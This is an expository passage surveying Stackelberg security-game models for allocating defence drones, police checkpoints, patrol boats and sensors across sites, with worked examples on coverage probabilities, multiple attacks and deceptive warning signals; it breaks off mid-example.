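# Security-game models for allocating defence drones across city neighbourhoods

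## The allocation problem and the basic security game

A security game is a mathematical model in which a defender has a few mobile guards and many places worth guarding, and an attacker can study the guards before choosing where to strike. Work on such models grew quickly from around 2006, starting with a plan for dividing police resources among the eight terminals of Los Angeles International Airport. Security agencies have since used them to schedule checkpoints, air marshals and coast guard boats (Sinha, Fang et al., 2018, *Stackelberg Security Games*). *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (Mutzari, Deb et al., 2025) applies the approach to a city that uses its own drones to defend against several attack drones at once.

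The European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026) describes an imbalance between cheap threats and "scarce defensive means", and lists airports, ports, power plants and crowded public spaces among the places of concern. A defender can respond to a hostile drone with an interceptor drone, which flies at the intruder and disables it. The US Army's Coyote, for example, is a one-way, radar-guided interceptor launched from the ground. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025) reports that it had made 170 successful interceptions by 2024, yet Army officials doubt that it is worth its price against cheap drones. A city on a normal budget will therefore own fewer interceptors than it has places to protect. Those places also differ in value, and the attacker chooses which one to target.

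### Sites, payoffs and coverage

A *site* is any place the attacker might strike (much of the literature says "target"). A *patrol* is a route that takes one guard past several sites. An *interception* is the act of stopping an attack before it does damage. A site is *covered* if a guard is there when the attack comes.

A *payoff* is a number that measures how good or bad an outcome is for one side. Each site has four payoffs, because the defender and the attacker each have one for an attack on the site when it is covered and one for when it is uncovered. *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) gives an example in which the defender gets 5 if the attacked site is covered and −20 if it is not, while the attacker gets −10 and 30. A security game adds two restrictions. Covering a site must raise the defender's payoff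 and lower the attacker's for an attack there, and the payoffs must depend only on which site is attacked and whether it is covered, so guards at other sites do not affect them.

A *mixed strategy* is a plan that picks among several deployments at random, with set probabilities. It gives each site a *coverage probability*, the chance that the site is protected. Suppose two drones guard sites 1 and 2 on half the days, chosen at random, and sites 2 and 3 on the other half. The coverage probabilities are then 0.5, 1 and 0.5, which add up to two, the number of drones. Conversely, some random schedule can achieve any list of probabilities whose total does not exceed the number of drones.

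Working with coverage probabilities instead of full deployments greatly reduces the computation. With 100 sites and 10 guards, Kiekintveld and colleagues point out, there are about 17 trillion possible deployments but only 100 coverage probabilities. The shortcut can fail when guards must cover sites in fixed bundles, as an air marshal does when flying out on one flight and back on another. Some sets of probabilities then stay within the number of guards available but cannot be produced by any randomised schedule.

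If a site with the example payoffs above is covered with probability *c*, the attacker's expected payoff from striking it is −10*c* + 30(1 − *c*) = 30 − 40*c*, which is positive when *c* is below three quarters. The defender's expected payoff from the same attack is 25*c* − 20.

### Why the defender moves first

An attacker who watches a fixed deployment can learn which places are unguarded. If the city's only drone is above the power station every day, anyone who watches for a week can attack the hospital, confident that it will be unguarded. If the drone's position is chosen at random each day, the attacker can learn only the probability that each place is guarded.

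Security games model the two sides as moving in turn. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, after a model of competition between two firms. A leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it and then acts. The defender leads because an attacker can watch a city's routine for months, while a planned attack happens only once. The attacker's *best response* is the site with the highest expected payoff for the attacker, given the defender's mixed strategy.

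Moving first does not hurt a leader who can commit to choosing among her options with set probabilities, and it can help her. In rock-paper-scissors, it would hurt her if she had to name a single move. An and Tambe, in *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview*, give an example in which the leader chooses *a* or *b* and the follower replies with *c* or *d*. Option *a* gives the leader 3 against *c* and 5 against *d*, while *b* gives her 2 and 4, so *a* is better for her whatever the follower does. But a follower who expects *a* will reply with *c*, which leaves the leader with 3. If she commits to *b* instead, the follower's better reply is *d* and she gets 4. If she commits to a coin toss between *a* and *b*, the follower still prefers *d*, and she averages 4.5.

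Real attackers may not watch the defender before they strike. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, object that surveillance is costly and that some measures, such as undercover officers, are hard to see. An attacker who skips surveillance is in effect choosing at the same time as the defender, so the appropriate solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing only its own. Their main result largely answers this objection. If a guard who can cover a set of sites can also cover any subset of it, the defender's best commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, so she need not know whether the attacker is watching. This does not hold in general when the attacker can hit several sites at once, which matters for a city that expects more than one drone.

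### Two sites and one drone

In a simple example, a city has one defence drone and two sites, worth 12 and 8. If the drone is at the site under attack, the attack fails and neither side gains or loses anything. If it is elsewhere, the attacker gains the site's value and the city loses the same amount, which makes this a *zero-sum game*.

If the drone guards the more valuable site every day, the attacker hits the other one and the city loses 8. The city can reduce this loss by placing the drone at the first site with probability *c* and at the second with probability 1 − *c*. The attacker then expects 12(1 − *c*) from the first site and 8*c* from the second, and attacks the site with the larger value. Raising *c* lowers the first value and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. Setting 12(1 − *c*) = 8*c* gives *c* = 0.6.

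| Coverage of the site worth 12 | Coverage of the site worth 8 | Attacker expects from the first | Attacker expects from the second | City's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 0 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

If the city covers the two sites with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the attacker is indifferent between them and the city's expected loss is 4.8. An even split is also unpredictable, but it raises the expected loss to 6 because it ignores the difference in the sites' values.

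The loss of 4.8 under the best mixed strategy is an average. The city has a 40 per cent chance of losing 12 if the attacker chooses the first site, and a 60 per cent chance of losing 8 if he chooses the second. Under the fixed deployment, it loses 8 for certain. A city that could not survive the loss of the first site might reasonably prefer the fixed deployment despite its higher average loss, but it would have to include that preference in the payoffs.

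Keeping the day's draw secret matters even more, though the attacker may know the odds. If he could see where the drone was before choosing a target, he would always strike the undefended site, and the city would lose 8 on 60 per cent of days and 12 on the rest. The average loss would be 9.6, which is worse than if the city never randomised.

Adding a third site changes the best plan only if the site is valuable enough. If it is worth 4, the attacker has no reason to choose it, because he already expects 4.8 from either of the others, and the best plan leaves it unprotected. If it is worth 6, he would attack it if it had no cover. The best coverage then becomes about 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11, and the expected loss rises to 5.33. The best plan protects a site only if the attacker would otherwise choose it, which can be hard to explain to people who live at the unprotected sites.

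### When the attacker is indifferent

Under the best plan for the two-site city, the attacker does equally well at either site, which is harmless here because the city loses 4.8 either way. In a zero-sum game, it also does not matter whether the attacker has watched the defences beforehand, since the main solution concepts of game theory all give the same answer.

When a game is not zero-sum, the defender can lose a lot if two targets are equally attractive to the attacker and the attacker picks the one that is worse for the defender. Security games used in practice have not been zero-sum, because an attacker may care about publicity or the cost of the attack, which may matter little to the defender. The table gives an example from Sinha and colleagues with four sites and two guards, along with the expected payoffs.

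| Site | Defender's payoff, covered / uncovered | Attacker's payoff, covered / uncovered | Best coverage | Attacker expects | Defender expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / −1 | −1 / 1 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −1 / −2 | −4 / 2 | 0.33 | 0 | −1.67 |
| 3 | 0 / −3 | −4 / 4 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 4 | −2 / −10 | −5 / 10 | 0.67 | 0 | −4.67 |

The attacker's expected payoff is exactly zero at every site, so he is indifferent between them. The defender, however, loses more than nine times as much from an attack on site 4 as from one on site 1. The usual convention is that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. Her best commitment against an attacker who best-responds and breaks ties this way is called the *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*.

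The standard defence of this optimistic assumption, that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, is that she can usually make him strictly prefer the site she wants by changing her coverage slightly. For example, if she cuts the coverage of site 1 from 0.50 to 0.49, the attacker expects 0.02 there and zero elsewhere, so he strictly prefers site 1, and her expected loss rises only from 0.50 to 0.51. The convention also guarantees that a solution exists. If ties went against the defender, there might be no best plan, only a series of plans whose expected losses approach a limit that none of them reaches.

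The defence assumes that she knows the attacker's payoffs precisely. If he values an unguarded site 4 at 11 instead of 10, he expects about 0.33 from striking it, so the nudge of 0.02 towards site 1 no longer works and she loses 4.67. Korzhyk and colleagues concede that a defender generally does not know these numbers exactly. The danger is much smaller in the two-site city, because a plan that minimises the larger of two losses limits her loss whichever site the attacker prefers. A zero-sum game is therefore a reasonable choice for a city that knows little about who might attack it.

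### What "a defender is present" leaves out

So far, "covered" has stood for a whole defence, but a real defence must *detect* that something is in the air, *identify* it as hostile, *reach* it in time, and then *stop* it. Official descriptions follow much the same sequence. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA* (2025), for example, defines counter-drone weapons as systems able to "locate, identify, track, and intercept" enemy drones.

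Each step can fail separately. After a run of incursions at airports and energy sites, the European Commission wants to combine data from several kinds of sensor, because no single kind is enough. It also wants a reliable way to tell friendly drones from hostile ones, so that the authorities can focus on the right aircraft. It adds that a response at very low altitude has to come within seconds.

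The basic security game merges all four steps into "a defender is present". In the two-site city, a defender who is present always stops the attack. The general form also allows for losses at a covered site, as at site 4 in the table above, where the defender still loses 2 when a guard is there. It can therefore include a constant failure rate without modification. If a drone that is present stopped only three attacks in four, the two-site city would do best to cover the more valuable site with probability two thirds and the other with probability one third, and its expected loss would be 6. A planner who assumed perfect interception would cover the more valuable site too rarely.

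Other failures do not fit the basic game, which represents neither location nor time and ends after a single attack. A drone may miss an intruder because it was two streets away or because a decoy drew it off, and the chance of either depends on the drones' positions and the order of events. Mutzari and colleagues add both location and time and let the attack continue after the first strike, but they keep the simple rule that an attack drone is destroyed when it meets a defence drone at the same point.

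## 2006 to 2013: Random patrols over fixed sites, roads and ferry routes

### Checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport

In August 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began to use a security game to decide where to stop cars. The software, ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes), drew up random schedules for checkpoints on the roads into the airport and, from November 2007, for dog patrols in the terminals (Pita, Jain and colleagues, *Deployed ARMOR Protection*). The old routine had been easy to learn because the police staffed one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day and rotated through the roads in a fixed order (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, 2010).

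ARMOR builds a separate game for each time slot of each day. The sites are the inbound roads or the eight terminals, and their payoffs depend on conditions such as passenger numbers, the cost of the infrastructure and the publicity an attacker would gain. *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning*, by Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues, explains that security experts supplied formulae to turn any combination of these conditions into payoffs, so officers did not have to enter the numbers by hand. The formulae are secret. For checkpoints, the payoffs also reflect the chance that officers on a given road would catch the attacker.

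The police did not know who might attack, so the game includes several types of attacker, from well-funded terrorist groups to amateurs. Each type has its own payoffs and an estimated probability of being the attacker the police face. Every type observes the same mixed strategy and chooses its own best response, and the police maximise their average payoff across the types. Officers could still force or forbid a checkpoint at a particular hour, and the software warned them if their changes made the schedule much worse. Taylor and colleagues report that, in practice, officers did not change the schedules.

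The same article gathers the evidence that ARMOR helped. Two of its four authors, Western and Tambe, had also worked on the system. In one comparison, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule gave the police a higher expected payoff than six teams sent to terminals uniformly at random. This result comes from the model, which assumes that attackers have the payoffs the experts assigned them and always choose the best response to the police strategy. The researchers also paid volunteers to play a "pirates and treasure" game against different schedules. Some volunteers could observe the defender's strategy perfectly and others not at all, and ARMOR's schedules did better than uniform random ones in every condition.

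The payoffs are estimates, so Taylor and colleagues tried changing them. Quadrupling the police's losses from successful attacks slightly changed the strategy for two checkpoints and left those for one and three unchanged. They warn, however, that arbitrary changes in payoffs can change the best schedule arbitrarily. The tie-breaking convention, which could greatly worsen the defender's result in the four-site game above, mattered little for the dog patrols. The police did about equally well whether an indifferent attacker picked the best site for them, the worst or one at random.

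There is less evidence from the airport itself. In January 2009 police found firearms in seven checkpoint stops, including one haul of 16 handguns and four rifles, and made five arrests. Taylor and colleagues call these data "not conclusive". The finds are hard to credit to randomisation in particular, because a larger budget had also let the police staff several checkpoints instead of one. Nobody can count the attacks that the patrols deterred, and switching the system off on some days for comparison would be impractical and perhaps unethical.

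### One linear program for each site

ARMOR's designers had to compute the police's best mixed strategy. The standard method takes each site in turn and finds the defender's best mixed strategy among those that make that site the attacker's best response. It then keeps whichever of these strategies gives the defender the highest payoff. The result is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, because the attacker has to choose some site and the method has considered them all. Finding the best strategy for each site is a *linear program*, a problem of maximising a weighted sum of unknowns while keeping other weighted sums within limits. Computers solve linear programs quickly even when there are many unknowns.

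This approach dates from 2006, but in its original form it needs one unknown for every possible deployment. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010), in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, replaced these with the probability that each unit goes to each site. For a candidate site *s*, their program maximises the defender's expected payoff from an attack on *s*, subject to three conditions:

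- Each unit's probabilities add up to at most 1.
- The probabilities of the units that might go to a site add up to its coverage probability, which is at most 1.
- The attacker expects no more from any other site than from *s*.

With ten units and 100 sites, there are at most 1,000 unknowns instead of the 17 trillion deployments mentioned above. Giving each unit its own probabilities also allows for units that differ, such as a short-range drone that can reach only some of the sites.

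In the four-site game above, all four programs return the same coverage of 0.50, 0.33, 0.50 and 0.67. They differ only in the defender's payoff, which is −0.50 if the attacker strikes site 1 and −1.67, −1.50 or −4.67 if he strikes one of the others, so the method selects site 1. Sometimes a program has no solution. In the city with one drone and sites worth 12, 8 and 4, the program for the third site has none, because the attacker would prefer that site only if the first had coverage of at least two thirds and the second at least one half, which is more than one drone can provide.

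### From probabilities to deployments

The linear program gives probabilities, but the units need orders for today. Drawing each unit's site separately does not work, because two units may end up at the same one. Korzhyk and colleagues illustrate a better method with two units and three sites, where unit A can reach every site and unit B cannot reach site 1. Suppose the sites are worth 20, 100 and 25 in a zero-sum game, and a unit on the spot always stops the attack. The best coverage probabilities are then 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, which leave the attacker expecting 10 wherever he strikes. The units could share the work like this:

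| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Unit B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Coverage | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

If the units drew their sites independently, both would go to site 2 on 18 per cent of days and both to site 3 on 8 per cent. Site 2 would have a guard on only 72 per cent of days, and an attacker could expect 28 there instead of 10.

The solution is to split the table into complete deployments, starting with A at site 1 and B at site 2. This pair gets the highest probability possible, which is 0.4 because it leaves site 3 uncovered and site 3 needs coverage of 0.6. The next step is to subtract 0.4 from the two cells involved, choose another pair from what remains, and continue until nothing is left.

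| Share of days | Unit A goes to | Unit B goes to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Site 1 | Site 2 |
| 0.1 | Site 1 | Site 3 |
| 0.3 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
| 0.2 | Site 3 | Site 2 |

Each morning the defender draws one row at random, with these probabilities. Site 2 has a guard in every row except the second, so it is guarded with probability 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9, as required. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that such a split exists whenever each unit's probabilities and each site's probabilities add up to at most 1, and a computer can find it quickly. S2D2, the algorithm that Mutzari and colleagues published in 2025 for a city's defence drones, also works with a probability for each neighbourhood that a drone is present there.

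As in the air marshals' case, the guarantee fails when a unit covers several sites in one trip. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with four sites at the corners of a square. One unit can guard either the top pair or the bottom pair, and the other can guard either diagonal pair. If each unit chooses between its two options with equal probability, the linear program adds their probabilities and gives every site a coverage probability of 1. But the two units always overlap at one corner, so they guard only three sites at a time.

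In some of these cases, finding the defender's best strategy is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method solves every case in a manageable time as the problem gets larger. For identical units, Korzhyk and colleagues found a fast method for trips of up to two sites and proved that the problem is NP-hard for trips of three. When the units differ, it is NP-hard even with two sites per trip. A patrolling drone could easily pass three sites on one flight. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, though, and practical ones may be easier. The US Federal Air Marshal Service has used a program called IRIS since October 2009 to schedule marshals across thousands of flights a day, according to An and Tambe.

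### Several attacks at once

The attacks of 11 September 2001 and those on Mumbai in 2008 struck several places at about the same time. *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) therefore lets the attacker strike several sites at once. Each site has its own payoffs, and each side's total is the sum over the sites attacked, so losing both a power station and a hospital counts as the sum of the two separate losses.

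When the attacker can strike only once, any optimal patrol plan the city commits to also keeps his best payoff as low as possible. This no longer holds when he has several attacks. Suppose the city has one drone to guard its only two sites, a hospital and a power station, and the attacker can strike both. He will do so whatever the city does. If guarding the hospital reduces the city's loss by 10 and the attacker's payoff by 2, while guarding the power station reduces them by 3 and 9, the city should guard the hospital, even though guarding the power station would leave the attacker with a lower payoff.

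An attacker with several strikes ranks the sites by expected payoff and takes them from the top. There is therefore a threshold: he always attacks sites above it, never attacks those below it, and may attack those exactly on it some of the time. The defender has a threshold of her own. For each site she multiplies the chance of an attack by what a guard there would save, and she guards the sites with the highest results. When both rules hold at once, the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Korzhyk (2013), in *Security Games*, works through an example with four sites, three defence units and two attacks:

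| Site | Attacker's payoff, covered / uncovered | Saving from a guard | Coverage | Chance of attack | Attacker expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / 5 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.3 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 1 / 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 / 3 | 3 | 0.68 | 0.1 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0 / 2 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.6 | 0.97 |

The attacker always strikes site 2, although a guard is always there, because the attack still gives him 1, more than any other site would. His other strike falls on site 1, 3 or 4, which are equally attractive to him. For the defender, the chance of attack times the saving is 2 at site 2 and 0.3 at each of the others, so she has no reason to move a guard.

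Korzhyk's algorithm finds this equilibrium by starting with no defence and adding it gradually. At first the attacker strikes sites 1 and 2, which are worth 5 and 4 to him. The defender covers site 2 first, because a guard saves more there. When coverage of site 2 reaches one third, the attacker expects 3 there, the same as at site 3. Any more cover would drive his second strike to site 3, so the algorithm moves two fifths of that strike's probability there. The defender then gains equally from guarding site 2 or site 3. The algorithm resumes adding cover and continues in this way until it has used all three units. The number of steps is at most six times the number of sites. If there are several equilibria, the defender can use her strategy from any of them, since each works equally well against any of the attacker's equilibrium strategies.

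A defender whose strategy the attacker can observe would rather commit to a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, but Korzhyk proves that finding one is NP-hard here, even with one defence unit. The proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. In an example with three sites, the attacker abandons each site once its coverage reaches 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 respectively, and strikes the rest. The defender loses 10, 8 and 8 if he strikes them. A guard who is present does not reduce the damage, so coverage helps only if it is high enough to deter the attacker. With one unit, the defender can deter him from the first site and lose 16, or from the other two and lose 10. A planner who started with the first site because it offers the most protection per unit of coverage would therefore make the wrong choice.

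With many sites there are too many combinations to check. Korzhyk proved only a weak form of hardness, which depends on the payoffs having many digits, and he found a more practical algorithm for the special case in which a guard does not reduce the damage. A city could instead use the Nash equilibrium, which a fast algorithm can find, but the city might lose some of the benefit of committing first.

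### Stopping an attacker on the road

In the models described so far, guards protect a site by standing at it. *Urban Security* (Tsai, Yin and colleagues, 2010) models an attacker who has to travel through a city's road network to reach a target building. The defender places checkpoints on roads, and the attacker chooses a target and a route. The attack fails if the route passes a checkpoint.

Both sides now have huge numbers of options. A grid of ten blocks by ten has 220 stretches of road, and there are about 4.1 billion ways to place five checkpoints on them. An attacker who enters at one corner has 184,756 shortest routes to the opposite corner, not counting detours or routes to other targets. The compact method for fixed sites helps with the defender's side, but it still needs one constraint for every attacker route.

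A separate probability for each road also doesn't show whether checkpoints operate on the same days. Suppose an attacker's route has two roads, each with a checkpoint on half the days. He always meets one if the checkpoints are never out on the same day, but he gets through half the time if they always go out together. Adding the two probabilities gives his correct chance of meeting a checkpoint only in the first case, so a model built on such sums can overstate the protection.

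Tsai and colleagues approximate the problem to make it small enough to solve. Their simplified game grows only moderately with the size of the network, and a single linear program solves it. Two further procedures turn the solution into actual checkpoint plans and are proven correct under certain assumptions. The tests included part of Mumbai's road network, which existing algorithms could not handle because they worked only on the smallest networks.

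A year later, *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs* (Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues, 2011) took a different approach to the same kind of game. A double oracle algorithm first solves a small game with only a few deployments and routes. It then searches all deployments for the defender's best reply to the attacker's current strategy, and all routes for the attacker's best reply to the defender's. It adds both replies to the game and solves it again. When neither side has a better reply, the solution of the small game also solves the full one. The algorithm often needs only a small fraction of the options, but each search for a best reply can itself be hard.

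### Patrol boats and moving ferries

*Protecting Moving Targets with Multiple Mobile Resources* (Fang, Jiang and Tambe, 2013) models the defence of passenger ferries that shuttle between terminals on a fixed timetable. The defenders are patrol boats, which are faster than the ferries but have a maximum speed. Each boat protects every ferry within a certain distance, called its *protection radius*. The chance of stopping an attack depends on how many boats are in range. In most of the paper's tests, it is 0.8 for one boat and 1 for two.

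The game is zero-sum, and a ferry's value can change along its route, for example because the ferry is easier to attack while docked. If a single patrol boat is within range of a ferry with probability *w* at a given moment, an attacker who strikes then expects (1 − 0.8*w*) times the ferry's value. The defender tries to minimise the attacker's highest expected payoff across all ferries and times.

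The method divides the route into points and the day into short intervals, then uses a linear program to find the probability that a boat moves from one point to another in a given interval. The probability of arriving at a point must equal the probability of leaving it, and any move that would break the speed limit has probability zero. With 11 points and 16 moments, a boat that could reach any point in one interval would have about 46 quadrillion possible routes, but the linear program needs fewer than 2,000 probabilities.

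An attacker can also strike between the chosen moments. A boat that protects a ferry at the start of an interval may move out of range while the ferry's value is still high, and that value may fall by the end of the interval, so an attack in between can have a higher expected payoff than one at either end. The chance that a ferry is protected changes only when some possible boat path enters or leaves its protected zone. Between those instants the ferry's value changes at a steady rate, so the attacker's expected payoff can peak only at the ends of each stretch. Fang and colleagues add a constraint for each end, and the problem remains a linear program.

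These extra constraints made a large difference in a simulation with three ferries and two boats over 30 minutes. A plan that considered only attacks at the chosen moments seemed to limit the attacker's payoff to 3.50, but he could get 4.99 by striking just after the fourth minute. The full method limited him to 3.82 at any moment. It also beat a tactic that the researchers had seen in practice, in which both boats escort one ferry chosen at random and leave the other two exposed. The plan that ignored attacks between the chosen moments sometimes did worse than this tactic.

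Patrol plans with the same worst case can still differ in quality, because an attacker may be able to strike only at certain times, perhaps when the defender's plan is needlessly weak. Fang and colleagues therefore adjust the patrol routes one point at a time wherever this lowers the attacker's payoff at some moments without raising it at others. In the same simulation, these adjustments cut the attacker's average payoff from 3.40 to 2.88 and left the maximum at 3.82.

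The US Coast Guard has used the method since April 2013. Its main limit is that it can handle only a few boats. Protection depends on how many boats are close to a ferry, so the program has to track their positions jointly, and each additional boat multiplies the size of the problem. With only five points and seven moments, four boats required about 2.7 million unknowns, and the computer ran out of memory. The researchers put the number of boats in places like New York at three or four, so a coarser grid was enough there. A city map with hundreds of locations and a dozen drones would be far too large for this method.

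### Detection, reaction and repeated strikes

These models treat detection simply. In the airport model, the chance of catching an attacker is built into the payoffs. In the ferry model, a patrol boat detects everything inside its protection radius and nothing outside it. There are no false alarms, such as mistaking a harmless boat for a hostile one.

The defenders also do not react during an attack. A patrol boat follows the day's route even if an attack has begun elsewhere, and a checkpoint stays where it was scheduled. The attacker does not adapt either. He studies the probabilities, chooses a plan and carries it out regardless of where the patrols are that day. Fang and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that changing plans during an attack is difficult and risky for people with limited resources. They also assume a single attacker, because coordinating several would cost more.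 Both arguments are weaker for small drones, which are cheap and can change course in flight.

Like the basic game, all these models end after a single round of attack. The attackers in Korzhyk's model can strike many sites, but only at the same time, so neither side learns anything between strikes. But an attack drone that survives its first strike can fly on to another site, and by then the city may know where it is and have time to send a defender after it.

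## 2017 to 2020: Drones as sensors, and patrols that respond to them

A defender who learns of an attack while it is under way can send someone to stop it. Researchers had already added fixed alarms to security games. In 2018, *Strategic Coordination of Human Patrollers and Mobile Sensors with Signaling*, by Xu, Wang and colleagues, added drones, which can move from site to site. Police forces and wildlife rangers were starting to fly drones that could watch a place but not stop anyone there, so the defender in this model still needs human patrollers. In a city's defence against drones, interceptors would replace the patrollers, and cameras, radars or unarmed drones would serve as the sensors.

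### Patrollers, sensors and reach

The map is a network of sites, with links between adjacent ones. A patroller stops any attack at her own site. She can also stop one at any site within a fixed number of links, but she goes there only if a sensor at that site reports an attacker. Each site is therefore in one of four states:

- A patroller is there, and an attack fails.
- Nobody and nothing is there, and an attack succeeds.
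- A sensor is there and a patroller is within reach, so an attack fails.
- A sensor is there but no patroller is within reach, so an attack succeeds in full view of the sensor.

As in the earlier models, the defender commits first. She chooses a mixed strategy for placing patrollers and sensors, and a rule for the signals the sensors will send, such as turning on a drone's lights. The attacker knows the strategy and the rule but not the day's deployment, and he picks a site to visit. If he meets a patroller, he is caught. If the site is empty, he attacks and succeeds. If he sees a sensor, he observes its signal and then either attacks or leaves. If he leaves, both sides get a payoff of zero.

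Xu and colleagues illustrate this with eight equally valuable conservation areas arranged in a ring. The defender gets 1 for catching a poacher and −5 for a successful attack, while the poacher gets −1 if caught and 1.25 if he succeeds. With one patroller, placed at random, the defender's expected payoff is −4.25. They then add four drones, two on each side of the patroller, who can reach only the areas next to her own. The poacher meets the patroller one time in eight, an empty area three times in eight and a drone four times in eight. When he sees a drone, there is an even chance that the patroller is next door. He attacks anyway, because attacking is still worth 0.125 to him on average, and the defender's expected payoff rises to −2.75.

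The drones improve the defender's result only if the patroller is close enough to act on their reports. If the defender put all four drones two or three areas away from the patroller, she could not reach any of them. The poacher knows the strategy, so if he saw a drone he would realise that nobody could come, and the defender would be back at −4.25. Security games thus had a form of local response some years before anyone used them for city drone defence. In these models, a unit protects the area it can reach in time, and the planner has to choose that area well.

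Xu and colleagues prove that finding the defender's best strategy is NP-hard, even when the game is zero-sum. If there are enough sensors to fill every site that has no patroller, the defender loses nothing exactly when she can place her patrollers so that every other site is next to one. Deciding whether she can do this is the dominating set problem, which is NP-hard. Xu and colleagues' algorithm starts with a few deployments and adds better ones as it finds them, much like the double oracle method for road networks. It solved zero-sum games with 80 to 100 sites within ten minutes.

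They also tested how to split a budget. In games with 30 sites, the defender could afford seven patrollers and could trade each one for three, five or seven sensors. Even at three sensors per patroller, a suitable mixture did better than seven patrollers alone. Many sensors with very few patrollers did badly, as one would expect if no patroller can respond to most of the sensors.

### Warnings that are sometimes false

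The defender tells each drone in the ring whether the patroller is next door, which the poacher does not know. So besides reporting, the drone can turn on its lights to warn that a patroller is close.

Suppose the drone always gives the warning when the patroller is next door, and gives it with probability *b* when she is not. The poacher knows *b*. Before any signal, he puts the chance of a patroller next door at one half. After a warning, he revises it to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*b*).

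| False-warning rate *b* | Chance that a patroller is near, given a warning | Poacher expects from ignoring the warning | Defender's expected payoff in the whole game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −3.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | −0.36 | −2.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0 | −2.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.07 | −2.75 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.13 | −2.75 |

Warnings that are always honest leave the defender worse off than no warnings. They scare away the poachers whom the patroller would have caught, and the others can infer from an unlit drone that they won't be caught. Raising the false-warning rate *b* drives off poachers who would have succeeded, so the defender's payoff improves until *b* reaches 0.8. Above 0.8, a warning is such weak evidence that the poacher ignores it, and the defender loses the whole benefit. At exactly 0.8, the poacher is indifferent between heeding a warning and ignoring it, so the defender's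 payoff of −2.00 relies on the usual tie-breaking convention. A rate of 0.79 would lower her payoff by only 0.01.

The general condition is that an attacker who ignores a warning must not expect to profit. Let *p* be the chance that a patroller is in reach of a site with a sensor, *L* the attacker's loss if she catches him, and *G* his gain if he succeeds. A warning deters him as long as *pL* is at least (1 − *p*)*bG*, so the highest workable rate of false warnings is

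*b* = *pL* / ((1 − *p*)*G*),

or 1 if the formula gives more than that. In the ring this is 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1.25) = 0.8. If *p* is zero, so is *b*: a drone that never has a patroller in reach can't deter anyone with its lights either.

Warnings also lose their value as the game approaches zero-sum. In the ring, a poacher who ignores a warning at the 0.8 rate expects zero, but the defender expects −1.67, so she gains a lot when he leaves. In a zero-sum game, she would also expect zero, so driving him away would gain her nothing. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the gain from signalling shrank in this way, but the sensors remained useful throughout. If a city adopts a zero-sum game because it knows little about its attackers, its model therefore rules out any benefit from warnings.

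The argument holds only if the attacker knows the false-warning rate and believes that the defender will keep to it. Xu and colleagues reply that the rule is fixed in the drone's software, and that poachers can learn it by ignoring some warnings, because the penalties for being caught are often small and poachers share what they know. This is plausible for people who return to the same park for years, but much less so for someone planning a single attack on a city. A warning also works only if a person can see it and change his mind, which is not possible when an attacking drone follows a pre-set route.

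Experiments with people give the theory partial support. *Accounting for Uncertainty in Deceptive Signaling for Cybersecurity* (Cranford, Ou and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study in which volunteers tried to steal data from six computers, two of them monitored. Occasional false warnings worked less well on these volunteers than they would on perfectly rational attackers, but better than honest warnings or none. In the paper's own experiment, with 101 online participants, some warnings failed to appear and a few appeared by mistake. A rational attacker who gets caught without having seen a warning should become more suspicious of sites that show none. The participants instead kept attacking those sites at a high rate and became more wary of sites that did show a warning. Paid online participants may behave differently from professional attackers.

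### Missed detections and misread signals

The drones in the ring always detect a poacher, and he always sees their lights. Real drones over a park at night use heat-sensitive cameras, and in those images people resemble other warm objects or disappear under trees. Trees can also hide the drone's lights from the poacher. *Broken Signals in Security Games* (Bondi, Oh and colleagues, 2019) argued that a defender who fully trusts a poor sensor can do worse than one with no sensors.

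Suppose, for example, that a central site has links to three outer ones, and every site is equally valuable. An attacker gains 2 if he succeeds and loses 1 if a patroller catches him. The defender loses 5 if he succeeds and nothing if he is caught. She has one patroller at the centre, who can reach all three outer sites and, if nothing is reported, has time to check one of them. Drones watch two of the outer sites, without signalling.

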